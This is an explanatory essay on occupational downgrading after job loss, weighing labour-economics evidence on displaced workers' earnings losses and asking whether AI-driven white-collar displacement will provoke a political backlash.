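# Occupational downgrading after job loss and the politics of AI displacement

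## The argument from job loss to AI politics

Occupational downgrading happens when a worker loses a job and finds a new one in an occupation that pays less on average, or needs less skill, than their old one. Labour economists have long counted it among the harms of plant closures and layoffs. It now also matters to the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), because some commentators expect office workers who lose their jobs to AI and end up in worse ones to turn against the technology and the companies that build it.

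An invented case illustrates the terms. A claims analyst has worked at a health insurer for eleven years and earns $68,000 a year. The insurer installs an AI system for routine claims and eliminates her job. She searches for seven months, finds no insurer hiring analysts, and takes a job at a hotel's front desk. Four years after the layoff she earns $45,000, which is $23,000 less than her old salary. Economists would put her loss higher, because they define an earnings loss as the gap between a displaced worker's earnings and those of similar workers who kept their jobs, in the same year. Colleagues in similar jobs whom the insurer kept now earn $76,000, so her earnings loss is $31,000, or about 41%, which includes the raises she missed.

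She is a displaced worker, someone who loses an established job because the employer closes, moves, cuts staff or abolishes the position, and not because of their own conduct. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar official definition in *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). It defines long-tenured displaced workers as employees aged 20 or over who lost or left a job they had held for at least three years because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The bureau counted 3.3 million of them from 2023 to 2025.

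Her occupation is the kind of work she does, whoever employs her. Occupation switching is any change of occupation after job loss, whether or not it is a step down. If she had become an underwriter at the same pay, she would have switched without downgrading. She could also have taken a pay cut without switching, by doing the same claims work for an insurer that pays everybody less.

Claims analysis is white-collar work, a category that covers professional, managerial, clerical and sales jobs, mostly in offices. Because the category includes both corporate lawyers and data-entry clerks, a forecast about "white-collar workers" can be right for one group but badly wrong for the other.

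AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. Researchers measure it in different ways. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, for instance, uses the overlap between an occupation's tasks and a patent-based measure of what the technology can do. Suppose the analyst's job has six equal tasks: reading claim forms, checking them against the policy, calculating payments, writing decision letters, phoning claimants and settling disputes. If AI can do the first four, her occupation's exposure is two-thirds. That figure doesn't measure how many analysts will lose their jobs. The insurer might dismiss most of them, or keep them and settle claims faster. Workers with much lower exposure can also lose their jobs for other reasons, such as a hotel clerk whose hotel shuts.

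What is happening at other employers also matters. If her insurer has merely lost a large contract, a rival may hire her next month. If insurers everywhere need fewer analysts because software does the work, her job loss is technological displacement, meaning job loss from an occupation whose employment is shrinking because technology does its tasks. Fewer employers will then pay for the skill she spent eleven years acquiring.

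### Why researchers study displaced workers

Most people who leave a job quit for a better offer, retire, go back to college, or are fired for poor work, so they are not displaced workers. Comparing everyone who left a job with everyone who stayed would confuse the effect of losing a job with differences between the people. Workers who quit for a raise would make leaving seem to raise earnings, while those fired for poor work might have earned less in later years even if they had kept their jobs.

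Displacement avoids much of this problem because it is generally outside the individual worker's control, as Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* notes. When a plant closes, strong and weak performers lose their jobs together. Comparing their later earnings with those of similar workers elsewhere therefore gives a much better estimate of the effect of job loss itself.

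Payroll and tax records often give no reason why a job ended, so researchers who use them look for mass layoffs, which are sudden, large falls in one employer's workforce. They assume that anyone who left during the fall did not choose to go. This test is rougher than a closure because managers in a layoff still decide whom to keep. It also misses smaller cuts. If the insurer abolished only a handful of posts, the claims analyst would count as displaced in the government's survey but would not appear in a mass-layoff study. The three-year rule is meant to pick out people who had an established job to lose.

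News stories about AI can easily blur the distinction. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) retells a Guardian report on Americans who left white-collar careers because they expected AI to erode them. One of them, a former advertising producer, left to concentrate on acting and now works as a barista. Her path looks like the claims analyst's, and she may well earn less than before. But she chose to leave, and her pay partly reflects what she wanted to do instead, so her case should not count as evidence on displacement.

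This strictness excludes graduates whom no firm hires because AI agents now do the junior work, since they never held the jobs and so cannot lose them. Several of the political forecasts about AI are mainly about such people, and research on displaced workers provides little direct evidence about them.

### Seven premises

Forecasts of a white-collar revolt against AI seldom come with all their steps written out. In full, the argument needs seven premises:

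1. Displaced workers lose earnings for years.
2. Much of the loss comes through moves into lower-paid occupations.
3. AI will displace many white-collar workers.
4. They will lose on a similar scale.
5. Such losses change political behaviour.
6. The losers will blame AI.
7. Governments will respond by restricting AI.

The argument can fail if any one of its seven premises is false, so it is less likely to hold than it may seem. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9^7, or 48%. At 80% each, it is 21%. These figures are only illustrative, and most of the premises can be partly true, but they are a reason to be wary of going straight from "AI will take office jobs" to "voters will shut AI down".

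Much of the argument depends on the premise about lower-paid occupations. A displaced worker can also lose money by giving up seniority, by falling out of practice during a long search, or by leaving a firm that paid a premium, meaning that it paid all its workers more than other firms would pay the same people. If most of the loss comes from the premium, the analyst's former employer matters most. If most of it comes from changing occupation, AI could do more harm than an ordinary layoff, because it could shrink the same occupation at every employer at once.

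The people who build AI and the people who study labour markets have tended to disagree about whether it will displace many white-collar workers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years, while the economists whom the journalist Ezra Klein consulted were quite sceptical of mass joblessness. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026) said that no wave of AI layoffs had arrived by November 2026, though they expect a larger effect after 2027.

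Even if the layoffs do come, it is unclear whether an accountant or a programmer would lose as much as a steelworker did. Degrees, savings and contacts might limit the damage. But a well-paid specialist has more to lose, and the occupations they would most likely move into may be shrinking too.

The political premises raise different doubts. A person who has lost income may vote against the government, join a protest, or stop voting. Backlash here means a shift in votes, protest or policy demands against a change that people hold responsible for their losses, so it depends on blame attribution, or which cause people pick out. The claims analyst could blame the AI system, but she could as easily blame the insurer's management, the government, cheap labour abroad or immigrants. People can also blame AI for losses it did not cause, since a firm that is cutting staff for ordinary reasons may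 find it convenient to say that AI made it do so.

If a displaced worker blames AI, a government can respond in two broad ways. It can restrict the change by slowing, taxing or blocking it. Or it can let the change go ahead and compensate the people it harms, for example with retraining or wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. A government that compensates well might never face much demand for restriction, though one that does neither might also avoid political consequences for years.

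The conclusion could also be true even if the argument for it fails. Governments may restrict AI because of cyberattacks or chatbots' effects on children, even if no displaced analysts change their votes.

### Trade as the model

People looking for a precedent for the politics of AI job loss usually point to trade, and specifically to the China shock, the rapid rise of Chinese imports from the 1990s, especially after 2001, that cut manufacturing jobs in other countries. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, opens his Financial Times article *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'* with the workers who lost jobs to that shock and to Nafta, the North American free trade agreement. He says they had no professional networks or media skills, went unnoticed, and turned to a populist who voiced their anger.

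The comparison is appealing because AI resembles trade economically. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues describe both as offering new jobs and lower prices but displacing workers, and ask whether AI will provoke a backlash as globalisation did. An ordinary recession hurts nearly everyone, but a trade shock can ruin particular workers and towns while the country as a whole grows richer. The AI companies' own forecasts imply the same pattern for AI.

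But workers who lose jobs to trade can blame foreigners, and tariffs are a familiar way to restrict imports. AI companies are mostly domestic, and many of the threatened workers use their products every day. The comparison with trade therefore supports the claims about lost earnings more than the claims about blame and restriction.

### Who expects a backlash

The prediction that AI job losses will lead to revolt predates ChatGPT. In 2017, The Conversation's *Will the AI jobs revolution bring about human revolt too* described white-collar workers who would organise well, argue well, and win over a public that was itself out of work. Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar prediction in *The prophet of the 'Wired Belt' says capitalism is finally eating itself*. He expects the revolt to come from knowledge-economy cities such as Boston and Raleigh-Durham, and from professionals who "know exactly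 who to blame". He comes closer than most forecasters to setting out every step of the argument from job loss to AI politics, while the others each leave out some part of it.

The most sweeping claim comes from the Bloomberg columnist Adrian Wooldridge, who expects anger at AI to reshape world politics more than anything else in the coming years (*AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, 2026). He cites the Luddites, who smashed machines in England in the 1810s, and the American populists of the late nineteenth century. Job loss is part of his case, but he thinks the largest grievance is lost agency, the sense that software now makes the decisions, which people can feel even if they keep their jobs at full pay.

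Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects Democrats to campaign against AI and big technology companies over jobs, and Republicans to be on the defensive because of their ties to the industry (*AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*). But he thinks it would be a mistake to count on this leading to strong AI regulation. In an interview before the 2026 midterm elections, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he argued that a few local shocks among junior office workers would be enough to set off a crisis, because far more families can imagine their own child being shut out of a career than can imagine being a 60-year-old steelworker.

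*The Coming AI Backlash*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2025 by the political scientist Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, predicts that workers will be furious and that there will be a backlash at the polls if the disruption is large. Magistro and her colleagues worry most that politicians will respond with barriers to immigration and trade, which would do nothing to stop firms adopting AI. Their concern gives a reason to doubt that the backlash would be directed at AI.

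McGuire goes further on regulation in a Council on Foreign Relations essay with the same title, *The Coming AI Backlash*. He predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election and that near-zero federal regulation cannot last. He names job losses as one source of pressure, alongside dangerous misuse and government surveillance.

### Who doubts it

The commentator Matthew Yglesias thinks people are misreading the protests against data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs. In *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* (2026), he argues that the opponents are worried about local effects, not about AI. If he is right, a blocked building permit in one county is very weak evidence of how a laid-off analyst in another will vote.

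Another objection is that exposed workers may expect to gain from AI. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that people in highly exposed occupations tend to expect higher pay from it. The paper argues that as long as they expect the gains to outweigh the risk, exposure should reduce their support for redistribution and for the parties that offer it. This applies to people still in work, and the effect could reverse quickly if many of them lost their jobs.

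In May 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall saw anxiety about AI but no backlash, by which he means concrete demands for punitive policies. That is a stricter test than dislike of AI in a poll. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, on his site Free Systems, he guesses that a backlash would begin if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and there was a clear public story that AI was responsible. He admits that the two-point figure is arbitrary.

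## How much displaced workers lose, and for how long

The claim that displaced workers lose earnings for years is only as reliable as the comparison with similar workers who kept their jobs, because nobody can observe what displaced workers would have earned if they had kept theirs.

### How economists measure the loss

The standard method is the event study. Researchers use payroll or tax records covering many years to find mass layoffs, usually defined as a fall of 30% or more in a firm's workforce. The displaced group consists of workers who had been at the firm for several years and left while it was shrinking. The comparison group consists of workers of similar age and tenure who kept their jobs, mostly at other firms. For each year before and after the layoff, researchers estimate how far the displaced workers' earnings fell short of what the comparison group's pay would predict.

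An invented example shows why the comparison group matters. A laboratory technician and similar technicians at other firms each earn $50,000. Her company gets into trouble and cuts her hours, so she earns $46,000 in her last full year there, while the others earn $52,000. Then the company closes. Five years later, she earns $46,000 at a new firm and the others earn $58,000.

Comparing her new pay with her pay in that last year shows no loss. Comparing it with her pay before the trouble began shows a loss of $4,000. An event study gives a loss of $12,000, or 24% of her old pay, because it also counts the raises she missed, and the other technicians' raises are the best available guide to those.

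Most of the studies below divide the gap by the worker's earnings before the job loss. Calculated this way, the claims analyst's loss is 46%, not 41%.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, applied the method to U.S. Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008. They ran this regression separately for each year in which workers lost their jobs:

eᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + λₜēᵢ + βXᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

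Here eᵢₜ is the earnings of worker i in year t, adjusted for inflation. The terms on the right do the following:

- αᵢ is the worker effect, a constant for each person. It absorbs anything lasting that raises or lowers their pay by the same amount every year. If the technician had always earned $3,000 less than the others, αᵢ would stop that $3,000 from counting as a loss.
- γₜ is the year effect, which captures whatever happened to everyone's pay in year t, such as a recession.
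- λₜēᵢ lets high earners' pay grow faster or slower than low earners' pay. ēᵢ is the worker's average earnings in the five years before the layoff.
- βXᵢₜ allows for the usual rise and flattening of pay with age.
- Dᵏᵢₜ is an indicator that equals 1 if year t is the worker's kth year of displacement, counting the year of the layoff as year 1, and 0 otherwise. It is always 0 for the comparison group. Its coefficient, δₖ, is the earnings loss in that year.
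- uᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If every displaced worker were like the technician, δ₆ would be −$12,000. The indicators start six years before the last year at the old firm, so the regression also captures losses that begin before the layoff, like her reduced hours. They also help check the comparison group, because if a gap opened long before the firm got into trouble, the two groups probably weren't similar to begin with.

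### Pennsylvania and the recession of the early 1980s

Most later work builds on *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), which became a journal article in 1993. It uses quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers. The sample had 9,568 workers who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in it had worked for their firm since at least 1974, and most of those who left were in their 30s or 40s.

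Six years later, workers who left during mass layoffs were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of about 25% of their former pay. The gap hardly narrowed after the first three years. Workers who left firms that weren't shrinking as much caught up within three to five years, probably because many of them had quit. Losses were also large outside manufacturing.

Displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before the layoff, and by the final quarter before it they were about $1,000 below the expected level. If Jacobson and colleagues had compared later earnings with only one year of earlier pay, their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50% smaller.

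Pennsylvania's weak economy in the early 1980s explains only part of what its displaced workers lost. The average long-term earnings loss was $700 a quarter larger around Pittsburgh than around Philadelphia, where the economy was stronger. But the researchers estimated that if the whole state had been as strong as the Philadelphia area, the statewide average loss would have fallen by only 30%.

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched Pennsylvania men's earnings records to Social Security death records and found that death rates rose by up to 100% soon after job loss and stayed higher for 20 years. If the difference lasted, it would shorten life by 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case and expect smaller effects in most other times and places.

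National records show a similar earnings pattern. Von Wachter, Song and Manchester found that workers displaced in the early 1980s at first lost more than 30% of their former annual pay. Twenty years later, they still earned 15% to 20% less than expected from the comparison group's earnings. Davis and von Wachter build on these estimates. In *The Long-Term Impact of Job Displacement in Germany During the 1982 Recession*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender used comparable data and methods and found smaller losses, of 10% to 15%, that also lasted at least 15 years.

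### Losing a job in good times and bad

Those studies all cover a deep recession, so their estimates could be too high for an ordinary year. Davis and von Wachter compared men who lost jobs in recessions with men who lost them in expansions between 1980 and 2005. In the first year, men displaced in recessions lost 39% of their former pay, and men displaced in expansions lost 25%. Ten to twenty years later, the loss was still 15% to 20% for men displaced in recessions and about 10% for the others.

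They added up 20 years of losses from a job loss as a present value, which gives less weight to money lost further in the future. At their discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar lost in the eleventh year counts as about 61 cents. Because many of the workers hadn't yet been followed for 20 years, they assumed that losses shrink at a steady rate after the tenth year.

On average the total came to $77,557 in 2000 dollars, or 1.7 years of former pay. It varied a good deal with the national unemployment rate in the year of the layoff:

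| Unemployment rate when the job was lost | Loss in years of former pay | Loss as a share of expected earnings over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

People usually quote the figure in the bottom row, but it is based on the least data. Unemployment was that high for only about two of the 26 years (8%), all in the early 1980s. The top row matters more for the premise because it shows that a displaced man lost about a year's pay even when jobs were plentiful.

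These estimates are for men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with at least 50 employees. Such men made up about a third of male workers of that age in the industries the records covered. Women with the same tenure lost slightly less, an average of 1.5 years of pay. The estimates don't apply to every layoff. Davis and von Wachter put U.S. layoffs at about 9 million a quarter in 2011 and think that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship.

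### Do the estimates compare the right people?

Managers may lay off people whose pay would have stagnated anyway, which would inflate the estimated losses. The worker effect accounts for someone who has always earned less, but not for someone whose raises were about to stop. Jacobson and colleagues therefore gave each worker a separate growth trend, and the estimated loss got larger. Von Wachter, Song and Manchester compared everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including the people who stayed, with everyone at firms that didn't. A manager's choice of whom to dismiss can't distort that comparison, which gave very similar losses.

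The choice of comparison group makes more difference. The usual group contains only people who kept their jobs for at least three years, which leaves out anyone who quit or was dismissed by a healthier firm. Adding those people back cuts the estimated loss by about a quarter. In Pennsylvania, comparing displaced workers only with colleagues who kept their jobs at the same firm cut the estimate by about 20%, because those colleagues also fell behind workers elsewhere.

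It is also unclear how many people who leave during a mass layoff have really lost their jobs. Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin, in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, linked U.S. payroll records to a survey that asked people why they had left. Only 55% of those who left during a mass layoff cited a layoff, bankruptcy, sale of the business or slack work. The others had taken another job, retired, fallen ill or left for some other reason.

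But a worker may quit because the firm is failing. Flaaen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing how often people gave each reason for leaving at stable and shrinking firms. For example, if 1% of workers at stable firms quit for another job in a given quarter, but 3% at shrinking firms do, then two-thirds of those quits at the shrinking firms are due to the shrinkage. Using the real figures, they concluded that the firm's troubles had caused about 85% of departures. Correcting for the other 15% left the average earnings loss almost unchanged.

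Employers in Canada must file a form stating the reason when an employee leaves. Birinci, Park and See (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement*, matched these forms to tax data for 2001 to 2016. About 45% of the apparent departures in mass layoffs were only changes in the employer's identification number, for example in a merger. Of the real departures, roughly half were layoffs and a quarter were quits. The rest were for parental leave, illness, retirement and other reasons. The average loss was 28%, well within the range of earlier studies, but it was 54% for laid-off workers and 22% for those who quit.

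The two teams disagree about how to treat the quitters. Birinci and colleagues argue that if these people had been forced out, they would have done as badly as the workers who were laid off. That seems hasty, because someone who sees a layoff coming and finds another job first has still lost the old one, and the head start may be why they lose less. For a forecast about people whom firms dismiss, though, the 54% figure is more accurate, and the usual averages are too low. Part of that figure may reflect whom firms choose to dismiss, since the Canadian employers tended to let less productive workers go first, and those workers fared worse afterwards.

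People who never return to the payroll are another source of error. About 20% of the long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left their firms had no later earnings in the state's records. Jacobson and colleagues couldn't tell whether these workers had retired, moved away, started a business or failed to find work, so they kept only workers with some earnings in every calendar year. Flaaen and colleagues used survey answers to add back only the people who were out of work and still looking, which roughly doubled the estimated lasting loss.

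### How losses vary between workers

*Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) estimated a separate loss for each of 15,500 workers whose employers closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. Individual estimates show how losses are distributed, whereas an average loss of 25% could mean that everyone loses a quarter of their pay or that a few people lose nearly everything.

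For each displaced worker, they looked for people who hadn't lost their jobs and who had the same sex, education, industry and occupation. They kept the 20 whose earnings had followed the most similar path over the previous five years, and combined them into a weighted average that matched the displaced worker's age, firm size and past pay as closely as possible. The earnings of this "synthetic control" are an estimate of what the worker would have earned without the job loss.

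The mean loss over five years was 1.26 years of former pay, or about 25% a year. The most common loss was 0.28 years of pay, a little over three months. The mean was much higher because a minority of workers had very large losses, often including long periods with no earnings. Of all the workers, 3,631 (23%) earned more than their synthetic controls.

One of the firms installed and repaired heating systems, and 30 of its workers were in the sample. Their average loss peaked in the third year at about €18,000, or 38% of former pay. About a third of them had sharp losses immediately, but many others soon earned as much as their synthetic controls, and some earned more.

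Age, education, sex, occupation, town and former employer together explained only 17% of the variation in losses. A shorter account, *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025), calls the quarter of workers with the smallest losses "adjusters" and the quarter with the largest "casualties". Over five years, both groups changed industries, occupations and regions about equally often, but the adjusters did so straight away and then settled, while the casualties started later and kept changing.

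When Hanushek and colleagues sorted the workers into ten equal groups by size of loss, the six groups with the largest losses did not, on average, return to their earlier earnings path within the five years. The most common loss is therefore smaller than the typical worker's loss. Some of the workers who gained may also owe their gains to ordinary luck, because people who keep their jobs get unexpected raises and pay cuts too. The researchers don't claim to measure any one person's loss accurately, but their checks suggest that such noise can't account for the overall pattern.

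The German pattern also seems unlikely to hold in the United States. Davis and von Wachter report that in American records the median worker lost about as much as the mean, and for longer, which is hard to reconcile with a small group of workers with large losses driving the average. If the German pattern does apply to AI layoffs, far fewer people would have a serious grievance than would be displaced, and it would be hard to predict which ones.

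### The latest American survey

Long-run studies describe people who lost their jobs many years ago. For recent conditions, the main source is the government's survey of displaced workers, held every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 3.3 million long-tenured workers were displaced from 2023 to 2025, 746,000 more than from 2021 to 2023. In January 2026, 66.1% of the 3.3 million had work again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force.

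The re-employment rate had barely changed since January 2024, but re-employed workers were less likely to match their old pay. Among people who had lost one full-time job, found another and reported their earnings, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier. The earlier group had looked for work when employers were short of staff and wages were rising fast, so 62% may have been unusually high.

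The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* shows that about 27% of these workers had taken a pay cut of at least a fifth, while 23% had gained at least a fifth. Conditions were far worse after the financial crisis. Davis and von Wachter cite figures showing that in January 2010 only 49% of workers displaced in the previous three years had jobs, and 36% of those with jobs had taken a pay cut of a fifth or more.

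The chance of finding work depended surprisingly little on occupation. The 2024 rates below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job* (2024):

| Occupation of lost job | Re-employed, January 2024 | Re-employed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and office | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Natural resources, construction and maintenance | 54.8% | 67.4% |
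| Management, professional and related | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| Production, transportation and material moving | 73.7% | 65.3% |
| Service | 73.5% | 65.2% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes all five rates as little changed, even those that moved by eight points or more, because the survey reaches too few displaced workers to measure each group precisely. It does report a rise in unemployment among people displaced from professional jobs, from 9.4% to 20.4%. The survey cannot show whether AI contributed to this rise, because its list of reasons for job loss does not include technology.

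Losing a job looks much less costly in this survey than in the event studies, since half of those back in full-time work had taken no pay cut. But the pay comparison covers only about 1.3 million of the 3.3 million displaced workers. It leaves out everyone who was still jobless, had gone part-time or had become self-employed. It also covers a short period. Someone who lost a job in December 2025 was interviewed about a month later, and nobody was interviewed much more than three years after losing a job.

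The survey also relies on respondents' memory. People who soon found a better job may forget that they were displaced, or no longer think of the job loss as displacement, so Flaaen and colleagues preferred a survey that covered recent months.

Above all, it has no comparison group and only compares current pay with pay in the lost job. If the laboratory technician's pay had returned to $46,000 within three years, she would be among the 49% who earn at least as much as before.

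## Moves into lower-paid occupations and other causes of the loss

The claims analyst and the laboratory technician both earn far less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. The analyst now works in a lower-paid occupation. The technician may still work as a technician, but at a firm that pays everyone less or gives no credit for her years elsewhere. Economists can't tell these cases apart in most American event studies, because payroll and tax records don't include a worker's occupation. They have to use surveys, or match surveys to the records, to measure how much of the loss comes from moves into lower-paid occupations.

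### What counts as a move down

Researchers can measure occupational downgrading by pay or by skill. If pay is the yardstick, a displaced worker has downgraded when

w̄(new occupation) < w̄(old occupation)

where w̄ is the average pay of everyone in the occupation. The worker's own pay isn't in the formula, so downgrading is not the same as taking a pay cut. An analyst whom a small insurer paid badly might become a clerk at an expensive hotel and earn slightly more than before, but she would still have downgraded.

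Overqualification differs from downgrading because it is measured against the worker's education rather than their previous job. A history graduate who loses a job processing invoices and finds another like it is overqualified in both jobs but hasn't downgraded. A self-taught IT manager who becomes a help-desk technician has downgraded, but she isn't overqualified because she has no degree.

Whether a survey records a downgrade also depends on when it is taken. If someone delivers parcels for four months as a stop-gap and then returns to claims work, a survey in the third month would record a downgrade, but one two years later would not.

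Ranking occupations by average pay puts them all on one scale, but it treats a move to an occupation that pays $100 a year less the same as a move from lawyer to bartender. It also doesn't account for the range of pay within each occupation or the reasons an average is high. Claims analysts may earn more than hotel clerks partly because insurers pay all their staff well, in which case some of the pay gap between the two occupations reflects differences between employers.

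To rank occupations by skill, researchers need ratings of what each one requires. In the United States these often come from O*NET, a public database that draws on surveys of workers and occupational experts. For example, it rates how much knowledge of computers and electronics an occupation requires on a scale from 1 to 7. Each yearly edition updates only about 100 detailed occupations, so some ratings are years old. Occupations also differ in the kinds of skill they require, as well as the level. A programmer who becomes a nurse moves down in computing but up in most patient-care skills.

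Surveys also misclassify jobs. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, matched survey answers to Social Security earnings records. Among workers in the matched sample who had spent no time on layoff, 43% appeared to change occupation from one year's survey to the next. That share is implausibly high, so much of it must come from people describing the same job differently or coders classifying it differently. Such errors also create false moves up and down among displaced workers, which makes the real moves down look less costly than they are.

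### How much of the loss comes from moving down

The most direct evidence is in the government's surveys of displaced workers. Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, pooled the surveys from 1984 to 2018. The sample has 24,920 people who had lost a full-time job in the previous three years and had another one by the time of the survey. Huckfeldt sorted their jobs into more than 300 occupations, ranked these by average wage, and estimated

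ln(new weekly pay) − ln(old weekly pay) = a + b·Down + c·Up + d·Recession + controls

Down equals 1 for people who moved to a lower-paying occupation, Up equals 1 for those who moved to a higher-paying one, and Recession equals 1 for those who lost their jobs in a recession year. Pay is adjusted for inflation. The controls include education, work experience, sex, race and the number of years since the job loss.

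The results are in log points. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of pay, or about 1% for small changes. A fall of x log points is a proportional fall of 1 − e^(−x/100), so a fall of 20 log points is a fall of about 18%. Economists use log points because successive changes can be added together, unlike percentage changes.

For the baseline group, white male college graduates who lost their jobs outside a recession, Huckfeldt's estimates were as follows:

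- Those who stayed in their occupation earned 4.9 log points less than before (a = −0.049), or about 5%.
- Those who moved down lost a further 14.0 log points (b = −0.140). Their total loss was 18.9 log points, or about 17%.
- Those who moved up did about as well as those who stayed. The estimated difference was 1 log point in their favour (c = 0.010), too small to distinguish from zero.

Changing occupation therefore costs little in itself. The extra loss falls on people who move into lower-paid occupations, who made up about 27% of the baseline group. Another 25% moved into higher-paid ones.

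These figures are enough to work out how much of the average loss comes from downgrading. If upward movers count as stayers, everyone loses 4.9 log points and 27% of people lose another 14.0. The average loss is 4.9 + (0.27 × 14.0) = 8.7 log points. Downgrading accounts for 3.8 of these, or 44%. Huckfeldt also ran the regression separately for people who had lost their jobs more than two years before the survey, which gives a higher share:

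| Baseline group | All, up to three years after job loss | More than two years after job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share who moved down | 27.0% | 30.5% |
| Loss of those who did not move down | 4.9 log points | 2.8 log points |
| Extra loss of those who did | 14.0 log points | 12.7 log points |
| Average loss | 8.7 log points | 6.7 log points |
| Part due to moving down | 3.8 log points (44%) | 3.9 log points (58%) |

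Huckfeldt concludes that moves into lower-paying occupations explain most of the cost of job loss, but this depends on how much of the movers' loss is attributed to the move itself. The 27% who moved down bore 59% of the baseline group's total loss. They would presumably have lost something even if they had stayed in their occupation, and excluding that amount lowers the share to 44%.

The share of the loss attributed to downgrading also depends on how finely the researcher divides occupations. When Huckfeldt used six broad groups instead of more than 300 occupations, only 11% of the baseline group moved down, and the extra loss was 11.9 log points. By the same calculation, downgrading then accounts for only about 15% of the average loss. Broad groups miss real falls, such as from accountant to bookkeeper if both count as office work, while narrow groups count trivial moves and coding errors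 as falls. The true share is probably closer to 44% than to 15%, because these false falls don't reduce earnings and so add little to the total, but 44% is not a precise estimate.

Huckfeldt also limits the sample to people with full-time work in order to study wages rather than hours. This excludes many of the people whom job loss hurts most. A third of long-tenured displaced workers had no job in January 2026. Including people with no earnings would greatly increase the average loss, and downgrading would account for a smaller share of it.

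The calculation also cannot show that moving to a lower-paid occupation causes all of the extra loss. Two claims analysts with the same education and experience can differ in ways that surveys don't record. If the less capable one is more likely to take the hotel job, she might also have earned less than the other in a new claims job.

### Is it only a stop-gap?

Downgrading can't be explained mainly by people taking lower-paid work until something better comes along. If it could, downgrading should become rarer as time passes after a job loss, but Huckfeldt found no such decline. In the baseline group, 28.6% of people who had lost their jobs within the past two years were in a lower-paying occupation, compared with 30.5% of those who had lost them earlier. The two figures cover different people, so some individuals may well have moved back up while others moved down later.

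To follow the same people for longer, Huckfeldt used data from 1968 to 1997 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same American families repeatedly. The comparison group was workers who had not been dismissed in the past ten years, so these estimates, unlike those from the displaced-worker survey, include raises that displaced workers missed.

In the year they lost their jobs, people who later worked in the same occupation earned 21% less than expected, and those who switched occupations earned 42% less. The stayers' loss fell to 6.4% a year later and was then too small to distinguish from zero. The switchers still earned about 10% less than expected after ten years. Most of their lasting loss came from lower hourly wages, which also stayed about 10% lower, although their hours took more than three years to recover.

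This part of the study compares stayers with everyone who switched, including those who moved up. If the people who moved up lost as little as those in the larger survey, the lasting loss for people who moved down was probably more than 10%.

### Why workers move down in recessions

People who lost their jobs in a recession were 3 percentage points more likely to move into a lower-paid occupation than people who lost their jobs in other years, and no more likely to move into a higher-paid one. Among those surveyed more than two years after losing a job in a recession, the average pay loss was about 14 log points, roughly twice the figure for other years. Moves into lower-paid occupations accounted for about half of that 14-point loss.

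Huckfeldt's explanation is that firms become choosier in recessions. In the model, a skilled job produces Z × h, where Z is the productivity of the whole economy and h is the worker's skill, while an unskilled job produces Z, whoever does it. Recruiting for a skilled job costs the firm a fixed amount, so the firm fills it only with people whose skill is above some threshold. When Z falls in a recession, each worker produces less, so the threshold rises.

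Suppose the threshold is 1.5 in normal times and 1.8 in a recession. A machinist with a skill of 1.9 loses her job, and her skill slips to 1.7 while she looks for another. In normal times she would find work as a machinist again. In a recession she falls below the threshold and takes a job as a salesperson. Her small loss of skill causes a large loss of pay, because pay in the new job doesn't depend on skill. She also recovers slowly, since workers in the model gain about 1% in skill per quarter in skilled jobs and hardly anything in unskilled ones.

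In this model, people who are only just good enough for their jobs lose more than anyone else, including the most skilled workers, because a small setback pushes them out of skilled work.

Davis and von Wachter found that job loss costs workers more in recessions than in expansions. Huckfeldt's model reproduced 44% of the proportional increase in cost. A version without unskilled jobs, in which workers could lose skill but not move down, reproduced only 17%. Downgrading therefore helps explain why job loss costs more in recessions, but more than half of the difference remains unexplained.

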